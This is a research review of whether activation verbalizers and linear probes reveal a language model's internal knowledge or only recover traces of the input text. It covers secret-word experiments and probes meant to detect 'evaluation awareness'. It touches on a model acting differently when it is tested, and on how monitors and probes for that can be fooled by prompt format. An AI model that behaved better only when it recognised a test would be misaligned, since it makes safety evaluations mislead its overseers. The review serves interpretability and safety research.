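Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined two methods of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call the model under study the target and the model that describes its activations the verbalizer. In the main experiments, both models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

The first method, Patchscopes, uses only the vector of the input's last token. Suppose the input is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The verbalizer continues a prompt such as "The official currency of x", with the target's vector in place of its own vector for "x". If it continues with "the New Zealand dollar", the vector must have contained something about New Zealand. Patchscopes needs no training, but it makes 32 attempts, inserting the vector at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, and an answer counts as correct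 if it appears in any of the outputs.

LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) passes the vectors of all the input tokens from one layer to a verbalizer. It first trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers, then uses only one output per question.

Earlier studies had evaluated LIT and Patchscopes on questions like the one about currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which an ordinary copy of Llama receives the input text and the question, but no activations. Over six kinds of question, the baseline and LIT each answered 64% correctly, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral-8B instead of Llama, the baseline did better than both methods, answering 68% correctly against 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

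So these questions don't require any information from inside the target, and a good score on them isn't evidence that a verbalizer has found any. But the baseline alone doesn't show that LIT works by recovering the text, because two methods can get the same score in different ways.

### Answering from reconstructed text

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers could be working from the input text. They trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from Llama's layer 15 activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

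Reconstruction from all the tokens' vectors was almost perfect, with a BLEU score of 95.5 out of 100 (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share). The best score from the last token's vector alone was 13.3. These last-token reconstructions tended to preserve the kind of sentence but not the names. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

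The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by each method.

| Question | LIT (all tokens) | Patchscopes (one token) | Original text | Text reconstructed from all tokens | Text reconstructed from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 | 44 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 | 21 |
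| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 | 49 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 | 39 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 | 5 |

Text reconstructed from all tokens was as useful as the original. It did worse than LIT only on the two questions about athletes. The original text also did worse on those questions, so reconstruction errors can't be the reason. The scoring may explain the difference, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens of the output and LIT had learned during training to answer briefly.

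Text reconstructed from one token matched or beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but did much worse on athletes and stars, which probably depend more on exact names. Patchscopes may have done better on athletes because the vector contained the athlete's sport, which Llama had worked out from the name, or because it had 32 attempts at a question with few likely answers. When Li and colleagues allowed Patchscopes only one source layer and one insertion layer, its scores fell to between 6% and 16%. The reconstructed text then did better on every question except stars, where both were near 5%.

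The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Their average rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues ran the same calculations one after another instead of in parallel. The comparison with LIT is therefore more reliable, and a verbalizer that only recovered the text and answered from it would do about as well as LIT.

### When the two models have learned different facts

A better test needs questions that only the target can answer. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. The verbalizer then had to name these attributes from the target's activations for "My name is" followed by the person's name.

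In one version of the data, the attributes were typical for the name. For example, Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. In a third, they made up everything, including the names, so one person, Thexyx Wyryx, lived in Lumina and played Prismcourt. Both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target model could usually complete sentences about these people correctly.

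Given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, LIT incorrectly answered with the country typical for the name 94% of the time. This suggests that the activations contained a trace of the name and that the verbalizer supplied the country from its own associations.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on invented people that the target had not been trained on. An accurate description of what the target had learned would score zero, but LIT scored 12–45% and Patchscopes 24–50%, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer could only have learned those values from its own training.

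The experiments are less conclusive about what the activations contain. "My name is" doesn't mention food or sport, so the target may not have retrieved those facts yet. In the version with up to ten values per attribute, linear probes on the target's activations were right only 18–38% of the time. The verbalizer may therefore have scored zero partly because the facts weren't in the activations. Its wrong answers are still a problem, because someone who didn't know the correct ones would have taken them for the target's knowledge.

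### Secrets that are absent from the text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism by training verbalizers on about a million examples. The training tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the tokens before or after a given activation. On their own version of the shuffled test, accuracy with open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. Accuracy reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

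Their strongest evidence comes from 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, but the activation oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer kind of verbalizer, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, processed the same text, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. Neither a trace of the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference, because both were the same in all three cases.

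Verbalizers can thus report something that only the target has learned, but it is much less clear how often they do so outside such experiments. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary number. They looked for neutral phrases that occurred in its reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and asked an oracle about the activations for these phrases. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information.

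The activations must have differed, since one token's vector almost surely identifies all the text before it. A verbalizer that recovered the whole text could have detected the missing number. This oracle seems to have recovered only the nearby words, which is consistent with its training. In well over half of its training examples, the task was to recover neighbouring tokens.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, try to make such shortcuts less useful. They train the oracle on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning but give it activations only from the earlier part. They chose questions that are hard to answer from the earlier text. In one test, they asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its approach to a problem. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, beating the text-only baseline,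 in which Qwen3-8B was given the full text. With only the last token's activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

The disagreement continues. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds explanations that draw on the verbalizer's processing instead of the monitored model's, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Someone auditing a model can't tell from a fluent answer alone whether it comes from the target model's training, the input text or the verbalizer.

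### Probes for tests that respond to their format

Linear probes add no knowledge of the world, but they can also pick up traces of the text. Researchers have recently used them to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when tested would make safety tests misleading. The usual evidence for evaluation awareness is a probe that separates benchmark questions from users' messages, but benchmark questions also look different, often with lettered options and a fixed layout.

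In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately, using the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark questions came from three well-known tests, and the users' messages came from a collection of chatbot conversations and were matched to the questions in length. A language model rewrote some of the users' messages as benchmark questions. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues.

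The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified as tests at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual opening lines | Users' messages | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' messages | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

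The usual probe classified text almost entirely by its format. It almost never classified users' messages as tests when they were rewritten in a formal style without the benchmark layout, so tone did not explain the result.

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt once format no longer predicts it. The second row doesn't establish this, because the two purposes still came from different datasets. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so the 100% score more likely reflects other differences between MuTual and the chatbot conversations. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. A probe that detected a general sense of being tested should have classified at least some of them as tests.

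None of this shows that Llama can't recognise tests, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it does. Format is a reasonable clue that a prompt is a test, and the model may use it too. But the probe would give the same results whether or not the model concluded that the prompt was a test.

### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with probes for types of reasoning. The researchers took three benchmarks to represent deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation), and gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last input token identified the type with 100% accuracy.

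However, each type came from only one benchmark, so the probe could have been identifying the benchmark. To check this, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each vector h from the question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction ĥ and probed what was left:

r = h − ĥ

Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

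This result is much weaker than it looks. Each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning, and each type to one benchmark, so removing information about one necessarily removes information about the other. Suppose that one number in the vector is 0.9 or 1.1 for deduction, 1.9 or 2.1 for induction, and 2.9 or 3.1 for abduction. Subtracting each benchmark's average leaves −0.1 or 0.1 in all three cases, so a probe can no longer tell them apart, even if Qwen used that number to represent the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this. They note that the procedure may remove genuine information, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length.

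They also tried to change Qwen's reasoning by adding the difference between two types' average vectors during generation. This did not work significantly better than adding random vectors, but the test used at most 15 questions.

The study does establish that the original 100% result can't be evidence for a representation of reasoning types. A better design would take different types of reasoning from one benchmark, with the same layout and similar vocabulary.

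### Context traces and dataset artefacts

Every prompt in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment ended with the words "Your reasoning and answer:", so the last token was the same for all 750 questions. Its vector could differ between questions only because attention had brought in information from earlier text. Consistent with this, the probe was close to chance in the early layers and improved with depth. The same mechanism lets a probe on "can" detect a preceding "that", but here the information concerns the layout or topic of a whole prompt. Probes of this kind often use the last token because it comes after the whole prompt.

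A dataset artefact, unlike a context trace, is an accidental correlation between the label and some feature of the text, such as lettered options appearing only in tests. A program that counts words or looks for option letters could exploit it without a language model. In the two probe studies, the artefact made the format useful for predicting the label, and the context trace let a probe read the format from a single token's vector.

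A probe can use information about the context even when the dataset has no artefact. The link between a preceding "that" and an auxiliary in a relative clause is part of English grammar, so it would still appear in a carefully balanced sample of ordinary text, and a probe could use the trace of "that". A dataset can also have an artefact that a probe can't use, because the vector contains no information about the context. At layer 0, for example, the vector for the last token of Sahoo and colleagues' prompts contains no information about which benchmark a question came from.

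Devbunova's rewritten prompts remove the artefact by breaking the link between the label and the format. But the vector still contains the format and everything else about the prompt, so the probe may rely on another clue, as it probably did with MuTual.

### Classifying a text or learning a model's state

Whether this matters depends on what the probe is for. Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on tasks such as identifying the topic of a news article or the language of a text from a single token's activation. These tasks are about the text, so an oracle that recovers the text and answers from it does what its users want. A probe that screens requests for dangerous content likewise benefits from a vector that summarises the whole request, whether or not the model itself had classified the request as dangerous.

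Even then, the probe has to rely on clues that still hold when it is put to use. Devbunova's first probe would be poor at detecting tests, since it misclassified 94.5% of the users' messages that looked like benchmark questions. A text-only baseline is also worth running, because if a model that reads the text does equally well, using the activations can only save time or computation.

A method that only recovers the input text can mislead when the question is what the model believes, knows or intends, and anyone studying the model already has that text. A probe may classify a prompt as a test from its wording, even though the model treats it as an ordinary request. A verbalizer may infer from a person's name that they come from Pakistan, even though the target model has learned that they come from France.

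Answering questions like these requires cases in which the text alone doesn't reveal the model's state. One way to create them is to keep the text fixed and change what the model has learned, as in the experiments with secret words. Li and colleagues suggest instead collecting inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently on their own. If the verbalizer's answer changes once it receives the target's activations, the new answer may draw on the target's knowledge instead of the verbalizer's own.
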